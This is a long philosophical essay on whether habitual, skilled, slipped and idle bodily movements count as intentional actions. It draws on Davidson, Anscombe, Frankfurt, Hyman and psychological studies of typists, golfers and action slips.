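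Di Nucci's argument from the popcorn study is less convincing. He accepts that the habitual eaters ate the stale popcorn intentionally, but denies that their beliefs and desires can explain why they ate it when others did not. They knew it was stale and disliked it, and changing hands affected how much they ate but not their opinion of it. A causal theorist can reply that their desire for popcorn and their belief that they were eating some caused them to eat. The causal theory is an account of what makes an act intentional, so it does not have to explain every difference in how much people eat.

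Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, makes a stronger case that people can act intentionally without seeing any good in what they do. He imagines Chris, who arrives at a beach where almost everyone is naked. Chris isn't embarrassed about his body and sees no benefit in keeping his trunks on. He thinks only that he doesn't go naked in public, and keeps them on out of habit. Owens holds that this makes sense as an intentional act because Chris acquired the habit by choosing to wear trunks when he did see some point in it. Habitual gear changes meet the same condition, since a learner driver chooses each one for a reason.

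### Standing intentions

Defenders of the causal theory reply that an intention can cause an act without arising just before it. Lumer compares this to setting an alarm clock. Someone who decides to post a letter on the way to work may put it in the box automatically when she passes, without deciding again.

Lumer supports this with an experiment in which people had to press a button as soon as they saw a signal. A black disc appeared very briefly before a black ring hid it, and people reported seeing only the ring. Yet they pressed the button about 160 milliseconds after the disc, however long the ring took to follow. He concludes that the intention they had formed on hearing the instructions was enough, and that they did not form a new conscious intention in response to the disc, because they were never conscious of it.

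Lumer applies the same idea to habits. Musicians and learner drivers practise to make their movements automatic. Other people form a habit just by repeatedly acting on a general intention, such as to drink tea at a certain time of day. He argues that in both cases the original intention still helps to cause each later act. But a habit such as biting one's nails under stress may develop without any intention that covers the later acts. He concludes that such behaviour is not intentional and not even an action, although people may be responsible for failing to suppress it.

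Lumer treats changing gear as a routine within a larger action. The driver's intention to drive home implicitly includes the steps involved. She may no longer be able to list them, but she once knew them in detail and now accepts them, "whatever they are".

Accepting something is weaker than intending it. The driver also accepts that driving wears down her tyres, but she doesn't wear them down intentionally. Markos Valaris raised a similar problem for a simpler version of the theory, on which every detail that results from an overall intention counts as intentional. An intention to do something strenuous may raise a person's heart rate, but she doesn't raise it intentionally. Lumer can answer this problem better by appealing to the driver's history than to her acceptance. She once changed gear deliberately as a means of driving, but she never raised her heart rate or wore down her tyres as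 a means of getting home.

Douskos thinks an overall intention may be enough to explain skill but not habit. When someone decides to tie her shoelaces, her skill explains how she makes the loops. A habit explains why someone does a thing at all. A man who starts shaving out of habit after breakfast may not have decided to shave, so he may have no overall intention from which the details could follow.

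The philosopher Randolph Clarke tried to explain habitual action by suggesting that habits produce intentions. He imagines Sam, who has a policy of shaving on workdays because he wants to look clean-shaven. When Sam finishes breakfast, he acquires an intention to shave without thinking about it. One of Douskos's three objections is that, if habits worked this way, everything people did out of habit would be intentional, even taking the road to the office by mistake on a day off.

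His second objection is that if intentions can arise unnoticed, it is hard to say how many there are. If the driver has an unnoticed intention to change gear, she might also have one for each movement of her ankle. If she needs no such intention because changing gear has become automatic, the same may be true of every other part of the drive. The whole journey would then be a single simple act, and she would do no part of it for the sake of another.

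Many habits are not policies a person has adopted. Sam may reach for the sugar bowl out of habit while trying to give up sugar, or always shave his right cheek first without ever having noticed. Douskos thinks Sam may do both intentionally, although Sam rejects the first habit and has no reason for the second.

The last objection works well against Clarke. Lumer can avoid part of it, because he doesn't claim that every habit comes from a general intention. But if Sam once meant to take sugar in his tea and has since changed his mind, Lumer would have to trace the act to an intention that Sam no longer has. That old intention may explain how Sam got the habit, but it is a poor reason to call what he does today intentional. Changing gear doesn't have this problem, because the driver still intends to drive home.

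### Knowing what one is doing without thinking about it

Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, argue that the causal theory creates the problem. Its defenders have to distinguish the driver's gear change from the movement of Davidson's nervous climber, whose belief and desire also cause his hand to move. They usually do this by saying that someone who acts intentionally acts by practical reasoning, or treats her reason as a reason. But those who explain habits by unconscious causes have already denied that habitual acts involve such conscious reasoning.

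On Kalis and Ometto's account, the driver changes gear intentionally if she knows, as she does it, what she is doing and why. If a passenger asked why she was changing down, she could say that there was a roundabout ahead and that she was going home. She can know this without having thought it beforehand or thinking it now, because people know many things they aren't thinking about. Di Nucci makes a similar point about a traveller who absent-mindedly follows the queue for a flight to London. She isn't thinking about where the plane is going, but she could recall it immediately.

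Kalis and Ometto argue that this account is consistent with psychologists' finding that people often explain their own behaviour wrongly. For example, people who run to catch a ball may say that it is falling at a constant speed when it is accelerating. In their view, such people are mistaken about the ball but still know that they are running to catch it.

A harder problem is that the driver might learn what she was doing only because the passenger asked. She could notice her hand on the lever and work out what she must have been doing. If that were her only way of knowing, she would fail Anscombe's test. It may be difficult to tell whether she inferred the answer or already knew it, though an immediate answer given with her eyes on the road would be fairly good evidence that she already knew.

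Anscombe's test gives sensible results for the habits that troubled Clarke. Sam knows that he is shaving his right cheek, even if he doesn't know that he always starts there. He puts sugar in his tea intentionally, even for no particular reason, as long as he realises he is doing it. Kalis and Ometto accept that people may carry out some habits without knowing it, and so unintentionally. They present their argument as conditional on Anscombe's approach, which they do not defend independently in the paper.

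Pollard, Di Nucci, Lumer, and Kalis and Ometto can all count the gear change as intentional, and none requires the driver to experience it. Kalis and Ometto require the most awareness, but this is knowledge she could express if asked, which is closer to Block's access consciousness than to experience.

### How skill differs from habit

A gear change can be both habitual and skilled. A driver may change down at a roundabout out of habit, without deciding to, and do it smoothly because she is skilled. If she bought an automatic car, she could lose the habit but keep the skill for years. A pianist who stops enjoying music may stop playing without becoming any less able to play, so devaluing an action's outcome tests whether the action is habitual, not whether it is skilled.

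The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that habits produce the same behaviour each time, while skilled people adapt and pay attention to what they are doing. Bermúdez and Felletti object that habits can be flexible too. Someone who picks up a coffee cup out of habit adjusts to where it is, and someone typing a familiar password can use one hand or two. Bermúdez and Felletti prefer Douskos's later proposal that habit is a tendency to respond to familiar circumstances in a practised way, while skill is a capacity to respond in whatever way suits the person's goals.

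In Douskos's later view, skill requires attention, but experts do not need to attend to everything. Di Nucci describes experiments by Sian Beilock and colleagues in which experienced golfers putted better when they had at most three seconds for each putt than when they could take their time. They also putted better while counting recorded tones than while concentrating on their swing. Novices showed the opposite pattern in both experiments. The experts evidently did not need to attend to their swing, and putted worse when they did. They still knew that they were putting and which hole they were aiming at.

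### Typists who misjudge their own errors

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump have studied how little skilled typists know about their own movements. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes an experiment with typists who averaged 68 words a minute. They saw four-letter words and typed either the whole word or only the letters they would normally type with one hand. They were much slower and less accurate when typing only one hand's letters. They apparently did not know which hand typed which letter, although they used the correct hand for each letter in ordinary typing.

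In a 2010 study, Logan and Crump used a program that secretly corrected some of typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. The typists generally took the blame for the inserted mistakes and the credit for the corrections. But their fingers slowed down after real mistakes, even those the program had corrected, and did not slow down after inserted ones. Typists often took credit for the corrections even when the researchers had told them that the program might alter their words.

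Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors both by comparing the screen with the word they meant to type and by monitoring their keystrokes. A typist may therefore control her typing with information she does not use when judging how well she typed. She types the word intentionally and can say which word it is, but she does not intentionally slow down after a mistake she believes she did not make.

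It is less clear that she has no experience of the mistake. Her finger may have felt slightly wrong, and she may have ignored the feeling because the word on the screen looked right and the screen is normally a reliable guide to what one has typed. The experiment shows that her report and her finger movements depended on different evidence, but she could still have felt something that she did not report.

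The typist's slowing probably helps her type accurately, but automatic corrections can also interfere with what a person is trying to do. Shepherd describes experiments by Mazzoni and Krakauer in which people moved a stylus towards targets on a screen. They could see a cursor but not their hand, and the cursor moved at 45 degrees to the hand's direction. When the experimenters told them about this and gave them other targets to aim at, they compensated immediately, but then their movements began to drift off target. Their motor systems were still adjusting to the mismatch between where they aimed and where the cursor went, even though they were already hitting the target.

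Taylor and Ivry repeated the experiment with 320 attempts instead of 80, and by the end the participants had almost eliminated the error. Some said afterwards that they had changed where they aimed to cancel the drift. So they had intentionally corrected the effects of an unintended adjustment.

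## Action slips, when a routine does something other than what was intended

The woman who cannot remember her drive home still arrives where she meant to go. Suppose that on Saturday she sets out to buy milk, starts thinking about an argument with her sister, and ten minutes later pulls into the car park at her office. She knew that it was Saturday and where the shop was, and she never decided to go to work. Psychologists call this an action slip, an unintended action that happens because attention lapsed and a familiar routine took over.

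### Slips, mistakes, accidents and weakness of will

The psychologist Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classifies errors by what the person intended. Someone whose actions do not go as planned has made a slip, or a lapse if their memory failed. Someone who carries out a bad plan as intended has made a mistake. The driver would have made a mistake if she had driven to the shop and found that it had closed down a month earlier.

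A slip differs from an accident, in which something outside the person's control interferes. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's example of a pedestrian who is struck by falling space debris and so fails to cross the street, but has made no error. Nothing like that happens to a driver who means to go elsewhere but takes the usual road to her office. Amaya points out in *Agency and Mistakes* that people who say "it was an accident" are often denying that they exercised their agency at all. A person who slips does exercise it, but doesn't do what she intended.

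Action slips also differ from weakness of will. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, describes someone who means to take out the rubbish but lies down on the couch with a book. He has formed a new intention and acts on it. The driver went to the office without forming a new intention, such as to finish some work there.

Mylopoulos adds that slips occur only in routines people have already mastered. A gymnast who attempts her first cartwheel and ends up in a handstand has not slipped, because she doesn't yet know how to do a cartwheel. Someone who is lost in thought and fails to cross when the light changes hasn't slipped either, because he does nothing in place of what he intended.

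### Reason's diary studies

Slips are hard to study in a laboratory because they are fairly rare and people pay more attention when an experimenter is watching. James Reason therefore asked volunteers to keep diaries. Clark reports in *Inducing Slips of Action* (2007) that 35 people in the first study recorded 433 slips. In a second study, 63 people also answered questions about their surroundings and their mental and physical state at the time.

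Most slips happened during highly practised activities, and many volunteers said they had been acting largely automatically. Slips were most frequent just before noon and between five and seven o'clock. These were also the busiest times of day, so people may have slipped more often simply because they were doing more.

Reason found four main types of slip. People repeated a step, such as adding an ingredient twice, or left one out. They used the wrong object, as when someone tried to brush his teeth with a comb. They also inserted an action that did not belong. Mylopoulos calls the drive to the office a habit intrusion, a type that made up as many as 40% of slips in some diary studies. Apart from omissions, most slips looked like actions that would have been right on another occasion, as the driver's route would have been on a Monday.

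Reason also noticed that most slips occurred when people had to decide how to continue. For the driver, this would be the junction where the road to the shop leaves the road to the office. But a later experiment, which Clark describes, suggests that a slip can start earlier. Botvinick and Bylsma asked people to make fifty cups of coffee and sometimes interrupted them. Interruptions in the middle of a step caused more errors than interruptions near its end, when the next decision was close. Botvinick and Bylsma concluded that people have to keep the whole task in mind and can lose track of it at any point, so the driver may have forgotten the milk well before the junction.

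The diaries include only the slips that people noticed. Reason acknowledges that many errors escape notice, and some types are probably easier to miss than others. For example, someone who puts sugar in his coffee twice may only think that it tastes sweet, while anyone who ends up at the office on a Saturday will realise the mistake.

### How routines compete

In *Attention to Action*, the psychologists Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed the most influential explanation of how routines take over. They call a stored routine a schema. A schema can be dormant or active to some degree, and it controls what the person does once its activation passes a threshold. It becomes more active when the larger routine it belongs to is under way and when the surroundings match its usual triggers. Other active schemas, the person's motivation and deliberate attention also affect its activation.

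Several schemas are usually active at once. Norman and Shallice call the process that selects among them contention scheduling, and it is enough in familiar situations. A second mechanism, the supervisory attentional system, biases the selection when a task is new, dangerous or needs planning, or when the person wants to prevent a habitual act. Because it only biases the selection, a strong routine may still run when the person's attention is elsewhere.

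When the driver reaches the junction, the car and the road activate her schema for driving to work, which she has done hundreds of times. The schema for turning towards the shop is weaker. If she were thinking about milk, the supervisory system would strengthen it. Because she is thinking about her sister, the stronger schema controls what she does, although she has no intention of going to work. Cooper and Shallice, in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, later turned the theory into a computer model that covers both everyday lapses and the more severe problems that follow brain damage, which may include utilization behaviour.

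The model can seem to explain slips too easily. Nobody can measure how active the driver's schemas were, so we could say afterwards that whichever routine took over was the most active. However, if the model is right, people who have trouble keeping their attention on a task should slip more often, and researchers have tested this.

In a 1999 study that Mylopoulos describes, Tom Manly and colleagues showed people a series of digits and asked them to press a key for every digit except 3. Those who reported more slips in daily life did worse. The difference disappeared in a version of the task that required less sustained attention but still required people to hold back when they saw a 3. This suggests that people slip mainly because they stop attending to the task, and less because they are bad at holding back. Clark taught 30 students a sequence of hand movements and then altered parts of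 it without warning. How often they slipped predicted both their performance on Manly's task and how many attention failures they reported in daily life.

The role of practice is less clear. Wood and Mitchell, in *Action Slips*, taught students to move a joystick left when the screen was green, to earn points towards jellybeans, and right when it was blue, to earn points towards Pringles. In the test, a picture showed which food they could earn. The screen then changed colour to signal when to move, and they had to ignore the colour itself. They made more errors when the colour was linked to the wrong direction, but students who had practised 240 times were no more prone to this than those who had practised 24 times.

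This result counts against the view that a response can intrude only after long repetition has made it a habit. It may not apply to the driver, because years of commuting are very different from a session with a joystick. In another version, the students saw both foods, with a cross through the one that earned nothing, and tried to earn a place on a leaderboard. The colour then had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy. Wood and Mitchell suggest that these changes may have helped the students keep the goal in mind, which fits the idea that attention can bias the competition.

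### Whether she drives to the office intentionally

The driver does not seem to go to the office intentionally, because nothing she wants that morning gives her a reason to go there. Her steering serves the routine, and she would turn round at once if a passenger mentioned the milk. Di Nucci's view that people do intentionally whatever they guide seems to imply the opposite, since she steers towards the office, stays in the correct lane for it and would probably correct the car if it drifted.

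She meant to drive her car and did so, which makes the driving intentional even though she intended to go to the shop and ended up elsewhere. The opposite answer, that the drive was not intentional, is right only about where she ended up.

*On Automaticity and Control* defines an action as controlled with respect to a feature if it has that feature because the agent intended it to, and as automatic with respect to that feature otherwise. The driver's journey is controlled with respect to being a drive and automatic with respect to ending at the office. In Davidson's terms, it is intentional under the description "driving my car" and unintentional under the description "driving to the office".

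The driver does not know that she is driving to the office. Shepherd and Carter argue in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Even if they are right, she is not driving to the office intentionally, because she does not intend to go there.

Pollard and another philosopher, Peabody, have argued that a slip has no intentional description. Davidson's man who spills his coffee thinking it is tea has a false belief that explains how the spill fits what he was trying to do, whereas the driver has no false belief about where the road leads. "Driving my car" is intentional, but it is too general to identify what went wrong.

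Amaya, in *Out of Habit*, replies that we should describe a slip one step at a time. His main example is the killing of Oscar Grant in Oakland, California, in 2009. A police officer, Johannes Mehserle, warned Grant that he would use his taser, then drew his gun and shot him. The prosecution argued that Mehserle meant to shoot, while the defence said he had confused the two weapons. A court convicted him of manslaughter. Amaya treats the shooting as a slip, without excusing it. Mehserle had practised drawing his gun for many hours and his taser for only a few. On Amaya's account, Mehserle intentionally drew the weapon from his right holster and pulled the trigger, but did not intentionally shoot Grant.

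This works better for Mehserle than for the driver. If Amaya is right about the case, Mehserle could have given a purpose for each step, because he was drawing a weapon to subdue a suspect. The driver meant to buy milk, and driving to the office has never been a way of doing that. If asked at the junction why she was turning left, she might well have said that she shouldn't be. Amaya also mentions people who have just moved and drive to their old home. Their case is easier, because driving there used to be a way of going home.

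But Pollard and Peabody ask for more than Davidson's criterion requires. The man who alerts the prowler acts intentionally under the description "flipping the switch", which does not include the prowler. The description "driving my car" need not include the mistake either. That description is enough to make the driver the agent of the whole journey, even if it is doubtful whether she made the wrong turn intentionally.

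A causal theorist might compare the driver with Davidson's climber, whose desire to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope makes him so nervous that he loses his grip. Amaya answers that in a slip the intention still shapes what the person does. Mehserle moved back, as one should before using a taser, and fired once, although his firearms training had taught him to fire two or three times. The driver's intention also had some influence, since she would probably not have taken the car to post a letter at the end of her street.

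Another way to defend the usual theory is to say that she briefly believed she was due at work. Amaya objects that beliefs affect many kinds of behaviour, while slips are isolated. If the driver had believed she was going to work, she might have brought her laptop or worried about being late. In a slip, she also recognises her mistake as soon as she notices where she is, without needing to be persuaded. These points do not rule out a belief that lasted only a few minutes, since it might leave few traces, but there is little reason to suppose she had one.

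Amaya concludes that habits as well as beliefs can connect an intention to an action. A habit supplies a default that has worked before, and the person follows it unless a reason to do something else comes to mind. Mylopoulos agrees that slips respond partly to what the person intends, but thinks we also need to explain how attention fails. Someone may pour orange juice on his cereal instead of milk when selective attention, which picks out the object to act on, fails. Failures of sustained attention, which keeps the task in mind, lead people to skip steps, repeat them or fall into another routine.

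Habit alone cannot explain why the driver slipped, because she has the same habit every Saturday and usually gets to the shop. Mylopoulos's account can explain it, because this time she stopped attending to her plan. But the account does not explain which parts of the drive were intentional.

### Being aware and still going wrong

The driver was awake and knew that she was driving, and the drive may have felt normal to her. Amaya, in *The Argument from Slips*, compares slips to perceptual illusions, because the agent cannot tell a slip from a successful action at the time. Hommel (2017), in *Conscious and Unconscious Control of Spatial Action*, argues that there is no evidence of voluntary action without a conscious goal, and that consciously intending to drive home may be enough for the rest to run on "autopilot". But the driver consciously intended to go to the shop and still took the wrong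 road.

Bayne gives a much more serious example. Pete usually leaves his young son, Oscar, at kindergarten on his way to work. One summer day the kindergarten is closed, so Pete has to look after him at the office. He parks, thinking about work, and walks in, leaving Oscar asleep in the back of the car. By the time he realises, Oscar has died from the heat.

Pete was aware of parking and walking to his office, and he did both intentionally, but he did not intentionally leave Oscar behind. Unlike a patient with an anarchic hand, he had no trouble controlling his body, and he could have turned back at any moment. He knew that Oscar was in the car and intended to look after him, but neither the knowledge nor the intention came to mind when he needed it. People can therefore be conscious of what they are doing and still fail to follow their plans or use what they know.

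Bayne goes further and cites cases like Pete's to support his view that information must be conscious before a person can use it directly to coordinate their actions. If the thought of Oscar had come to mind, Pete would surely have gone back. But a thought that comes to mind also becomes access-conscious in Block's sense. The case therefore shows that Pete needed access to what he knew, but not whether he also needed to experience the thought.

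## Idle movements, guidance and the space between reflex and intention

The woman who drives to her office by mistake is still driving on purpose. It is harder to find anything intentional in the way her tongue moves around her mouth while she reads. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy discussed this example in *The Will* (1980). He asked readers to attend to their tongue, hands or feet, and pointed out that they may discover they are already moving them.

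Hornett (2021), in *Familiar Paths*, sets out O'Shaughnessy's argument about acts he called sub-intentional. A reader who discovers that she is moving her tongue did not know it a moment earlier. O'Shaughnessy held that nobody acts intentionally without being aware of the action in some way, so he concluded that her tongue movement is not intentional under any description. But he thought it was still something she did. He wrote that a person in such a case discovers "an activity of moving that is performed by me".

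If sub-intentional acts exist, Davidson was wrong to hold that every action is intentional under at least one description. A man who spills his coffee, thinking it is tea, still intends to empty his cup, but someone who idly moves her tongue while reading doesn't seem to intend anything by it. Davidson's defenders therefore have to show either that her tongue movement isn't an action or that it is intentional under some description.

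### Movement under the agent's guidance

Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper *The Problem of Action* offers a reason to think that she is doing it. Davidson distinguished actions from other movements by their causes, but Frankfurt focused on what happens during the movement and held that a person is acting if the movement is under her guidance.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes Frankfurt's definition of purposive movement. A movement is purposive if something would correct it if it went off course, and if whatever pushed it off course would not also explain the correction. Suppose a current carries a swimmer away from the shore and she turns back. The current explains why she was off course but not why she turned back. If an eddy carries a stick out and back again, the eddy explains both movements, so the stick's return is not purposive.

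Some purposive movements are not actions. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and a mechanism keeps the widening on course, but she does not guide it herself. A spider walking across a table does guide its legs. Frankfurt used spiders to argue that intention cannot be what distinguishes action from mere movement. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs his argument in steps. What a spider does differs from what merely happens to it, and the same difference exists in people. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate, so intention cannot explain the difference in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people either.

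Another lecture, *Mind and Reality*, asks whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions, and refers to research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. A defender of Davidson could also deny that the difference is the same in both species, since perhaps a movement is a person's own because of intention but a spider's own because of something simpler. But people are animals too, and he would have to explain why they cannot also be active in the simpler way. People seem to be active in that way when they idly move their tongues.

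Guidance does not require the agent to intervene. Frankfurt imagines a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and so never adjusts them. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control and thinks it has to be passive, because if controlling a movement were itself an action, explaining action in terms of control would be circular.

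Di Nucci uses the idea against the causal theory. He thinks we readily agree that Davidson's nervous climber does not let go of the rope intentionally, because we can see that the climber has lost control. The same is true of the man whose shot stampedes the pigs, since he cannot control where they run. If action requires control as well as the right causes, an event's causal history alone cannot make it an action.

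Di Nucci concedes that this alone does not refute the causal theory, because its defenders may be able to explain control in their own terms. Mele and Moser, for example, require the agent's plan to guide what she does as she does it. Di Nucci allows that people have plans and intentions, and that these may help cause what they do, but he denies that control has to consist in causation by mental states with the right content. Idle movements give his view some support, since the reader seems able to control her tongue without a plan for it.

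However, the ability to intervene may be too weak a requirement for action. Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* applies the guidance account to a famous example from Frankfurt's earlier work. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and will take over Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Di Nucci argues that if Black had taken over, Jones would have lost guidance of his body and would not have been the one who killed Smith. But he also notes that, on the guidance account, Black seems to take part even when he does not intervene, because he could have. It would be strange to count the killing as partly Black's action for that reason.

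The coasting driver is also an imperfect comparison for the reader. He knows that his car is moving and is watching the road, but she cannot decide to stop moving her tongue until she notices it. Her tongue may draw back from a sharp tooth before she notices, but a mechanism could make that correction without her, just as one adjusts her pupils. An anarchic hand also corrects its path towards an object, even though the patient is trying to hold it back. Frankfurt's account needs some way to tell when the guidance is the person's own.

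### Whether philosophers put too much mind into action

Helen Steward argues that philosophers have made action too mental by looking for an intention behind everything people do. Her examples include absent-mindedly scratching one's head and fiddling with one's jewellery. Hornett quotes her as saying that calling such things intentional does "considerable violence to the concept of intention". She still thinks they are actions.

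When a woman notices that she is fiddling with her necklace, she accepts that she was the one doing it. She would also accept that she broke a vase by tripping, but Steward thinks she is active in the fiddling and not in the tripping. The fiddling also shows control over her body, which for Steward means being able both to make a movement and not to make it.

Neither reason is conclusive. Hornett points out that some people with schizophrenia claim other people's movements as their own, so accepting a movement as one's own is not enough to make it one's action. Steward first explained control as the ability to stop or change a movement at any point. Douskos objected that ordinary blinking and breathing would then be actions, and Steward conceded the point. She has since tried to explain agency as a power the whole animal has because its parts are closely coordinated. Hornett doubts the arguments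 but still accepts that fiddling is an action.

Steward's complaint is only partly fair to Davidson, who required people to have a reason but not to deliberate or to notice their reasons. Still, it is hard to say what the woman's reason is for twisting her necklace. If we said she wanted to keep her fingers busy, with no evidence besides the fiddling, we would be inventing a desire, which is exactly what Steward objects to.

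### Hornett's case against sub-intentional acts

Hornett returned to the question in *Are there subintentional actions?* (2024) and concluded that the case for sub-intentional acts fails. He argues that the main argument for them is structurally flawed and that two natural repairs do not work. He also argues that one of the main reasons for calling idle movements actions counts against calling them sub-intentional, and that a natural defence of the view that sub-intentional acts exist would leave that view with little theoretical importance.

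Hornett's earlier thesis explains a structural problem of this kind. Suppose someone asks a man what he is doing with his hand, and he discovers that he is fiddling with his hair. He did not know that he was fiddling with his hair, but he may have known that he was touching something, or simply that he was moving. His discovery shows that he was unaware of the act under one description, but for the act to be sub-intentional in O'Shaughnessy's sense, he must have been unaware of it under every description. However many descriptions we rule out, he may have been aware of the act under a less specific one. According to Hornett, this problem led O'Shaughnessy to give up the idea of sub-intentional acts in 2008.

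Hornett adds an argument from the bodily senses, which provide information about where the limbs are and how they are moving. People who have lost these senses can move only with great effort and after long practice. He argues that anyone who fiddles with her hair effortlessly must therefore still have them, and so is aware of moving.

He also argues that O'Shaughnessy and Steward confuse awareness with attention. Someone deep in conversation may walk through a park without attending to her walking, but she is still walking intentionally. Similarly, a person can be aware of the colour of a pot plant without noticing it. If so, we can be aware of an idle movement without noticing it.

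The argument from the bodily senses is the weakest of these. D.F. turns her hand to match the angle of a slot but cannot report that angle, and typists' fingers slow down after mistakes that the typists deny making. Information can therefore guide an effortless movement even when the person cannot report it or reason with it. Signals from the reader's mouth could likewise guide her tongue even if she cannot use them to say what she is doing. She may have some faint experience of the movement, but it does not follow that she knows about it.

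A better answer to Hornett is that awareness is not enough for intention. Anscombe's example of a leg jerking as someone falls asleep shows this. A defender of sub-intentional acts can argue that even if the reader dimly knows she is moving something, she has no aim in moving it. Hornett does not claim to supply such an aim, and argues only for a stalemate, in which nobody has shown that sub-intentional acts exist.

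Anscombe's question "Why?" is as hard to apply here as it was with the driver changing gear, because asking it draws the reader's attention to her tongue, and she may then be unable to say whether she already knew she was moving it.

*Illusions of intentionality* (Carruthers, 2025) describes behaviour that could be sub-intentional even though the person is fully aware of it. In one example, a bear emerges from behind a bush, and a hiker panics and turns to run. She may say afterwards that she wanted to get to safety. Carruthers thinks she is wrong, because her appraisal of the danger set off a powerful urge to move that took effect before she could control it. He still calls her running an action. If he is right, there are actions without intentions, and Hornett's search for a thinner description is irrelevant here, because the hiker clearly knows she is running.

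Causal theorists can reply that she wanted to escape the bear and believed that running would help. We could test this by asking whether she would still run without that belief. Suppose she had learned that running makes a bear more likely to chase her. If she still bolted at the sight of one, the belief that running helps would be a poor explanation of what she did. If she stood still, Carruthers's explanation would look less plausible. Even if he is right about the first step, she may run on purpose after that, much as a sleepwalker may begin to act for a reason only after the first sudden movement.

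### Agency as the work of the whole person

Pacherie objects to starting from intentional action. She first asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to count as genuine agency, and only then turns to conscious agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that beings incapable of intentional action can be agents. John Hyman has developed a detailed account on which people, too, can exercise agency without acting intentionally.

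Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, explains that for Hyman an action is an agent's causing of a change. Even cyanide is an agent in this sense, because it has the power to cause harm. Hyman therefore needs to explain why a person causes some of the changes inside her body, while only her parts cause others, such as her heartbeat.

Hyman compares a person to a university, which awards degrees through its parts working together, although no lecturer, office or exam board can award one alone. In people, he thinks, the parts that matter are the cognitive system, which includes perception, memory and reasoning, and the motor system. A movement is the person's own action when it results from these systems working together in the service of the whole organism. His examples of action without intention include ducking to avoid a blow, adjusting one's posture to keep one's balance, laughing,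 and talking in one's sleep.

Bianchi objects that some mental actions do not involve the motor system. A person can do a calculation in her head, or conclude that a theory of justice is false, without moving. Researchers have found that the motor system is often active when people imagine moving or read words for parts of the body. Bianchi replies that this activity may be a by-product, that people who have trouble planning movements do not always have trouble with concepts, and that no movement corresponds to an idea like justice.

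Hyman could leave the motor system out of his account of mental action, but the account would then count too many things as actions. The brain combines the colour and shape of a ball into the perception of a single object, and we do not think of that as something the person does. When a remark upsets someone, her cognitive system helps to produce the feeling, but being upset is something that happens to her. Bianchi thinks the original account, which includes the motor system, has the same problem. When a person sees a snake, her cognitive and motor systems together prepare her body for flight, yet she does not bring about that fear response herself.

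Bianchi proposes that a person acts when her executive system coordinates her other systems. This system holds information in mind, suppresses distractions and switches on the abilities a task requires. A birdwatcher looking for a robin, for example, keeps an image of the bird in mind, moves her eyes and ignores irrelevant noises. Many of these processes are unconscious, and Bianchi does not require an intention to accompany them.

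On this account, knee jerks and pupil dilation are not actions, because the executive system does not produce them. Bianchi counts ducking and unconscious adjustments of posture as actions, and gives the example of a boxer who keeps his opponent in view, ignores the crowd and suppresses the urge to shut his eyes. But the boxer is concentrating hard on a fight. It is much less clear that the executive system is at work when someone absorbed in a book shifts her weight.

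Idle tongue movements are even harder for Bianchi's account to handle. Bianchi says that executive functions explain how behaviour is directed towards a goal, and the tongue movement does not seem to have one. He notes that executive and automatic processes work closely together in habits and skills. But a driver who changes gear out of habit is still trying to get home, while the reader does not seem to be trying to do anything with her tongue. Bianchi's account avoids counting too many bodily changes as actions, but it may also exclude the kind of movement that O'Shaughnessy and Steward wanted to include.

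### From a knee jerk to scratching in sleep

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from unconscious or involuntary behaviour, through goal-directed activity like a spider's, to intentional action. The accounts agree about a knee jerk but disagree about most of the movements between a reflex and an intentional action. Hyman and Bianchi explicitly classify only some of these movements, so some of the classifications below are inferences.

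| Movement | Davidson | Frankfurt | Hyman | Bianchi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee jerk | Not an action | Not an action | Not an action | Not an action |
| Idle tongue movement | Only if intentional under some description | Probably an action | Probably an action | Unclear |
| Shifting posture | Only if intentional under some description | Usually an action | An action | An action |
| Scratching in sleep | Probably not an action | Doubtful | Probably an action | Depends on the executive system |

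When a doctor taps below the kneecap, the leg kicks, and nothing corrects the kick if it goes off course. A knee jerk is therefore not even purposive in Frankfurt's sense, unlike the widening of a pupil, which a mechanism guides.

"Shifting posture" covers more than one kind of movement. People constantly make small corrections to keep their balance, and would have no answer if asked why they made a particular one. But a man who shifts in his chair may be able to say straight away that his back was stiff. If he already knew that he was moving and why, his movement was intentional, however little he was thinking about it. Reasons of this kind are easier to find for shifting in a chair than for moving one's tongue.

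Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, would put the tongue movement much lower on the scale. She holds that behaviour becomes action only when the agent's own intention helps cause it. She places absent-minded behaviour, such as putting one's keys down somewhere without realising it, in the same "zombie-like" category as the movements of an anarchic hand. Distracted driving falls outside this category because the driver still has a general intention to reach her destination.

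Rigato describes zombie-like behaviour as something a person cannot stop or control. That is true of an anarchic hand, but not of every case she groups with it. Someone who notices that she is about to leave her keys in the fridge can take them out again. The reader can likewise stop moving her tongue as soon as she notices the movement. This is a good reason to count the movement as something she does, even if nobody can find a description under which she does it intentionally.

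Scratching in sleep is harder to classify. The sleeper's hand finds the itch, so the movement is purposive. But a waking person who scratches absent-mindedly will usually stop when she realises she is hurting herself, whereas a sleeper may be unable to intervene without waking. On Frankfurt's account, this suggests that a mechanism, rather than the sleeper, is guiding the hand. Hyman counts talking in one's sleep as an action, so he would probably count scratching too, provided the cognitive system contributes to it.

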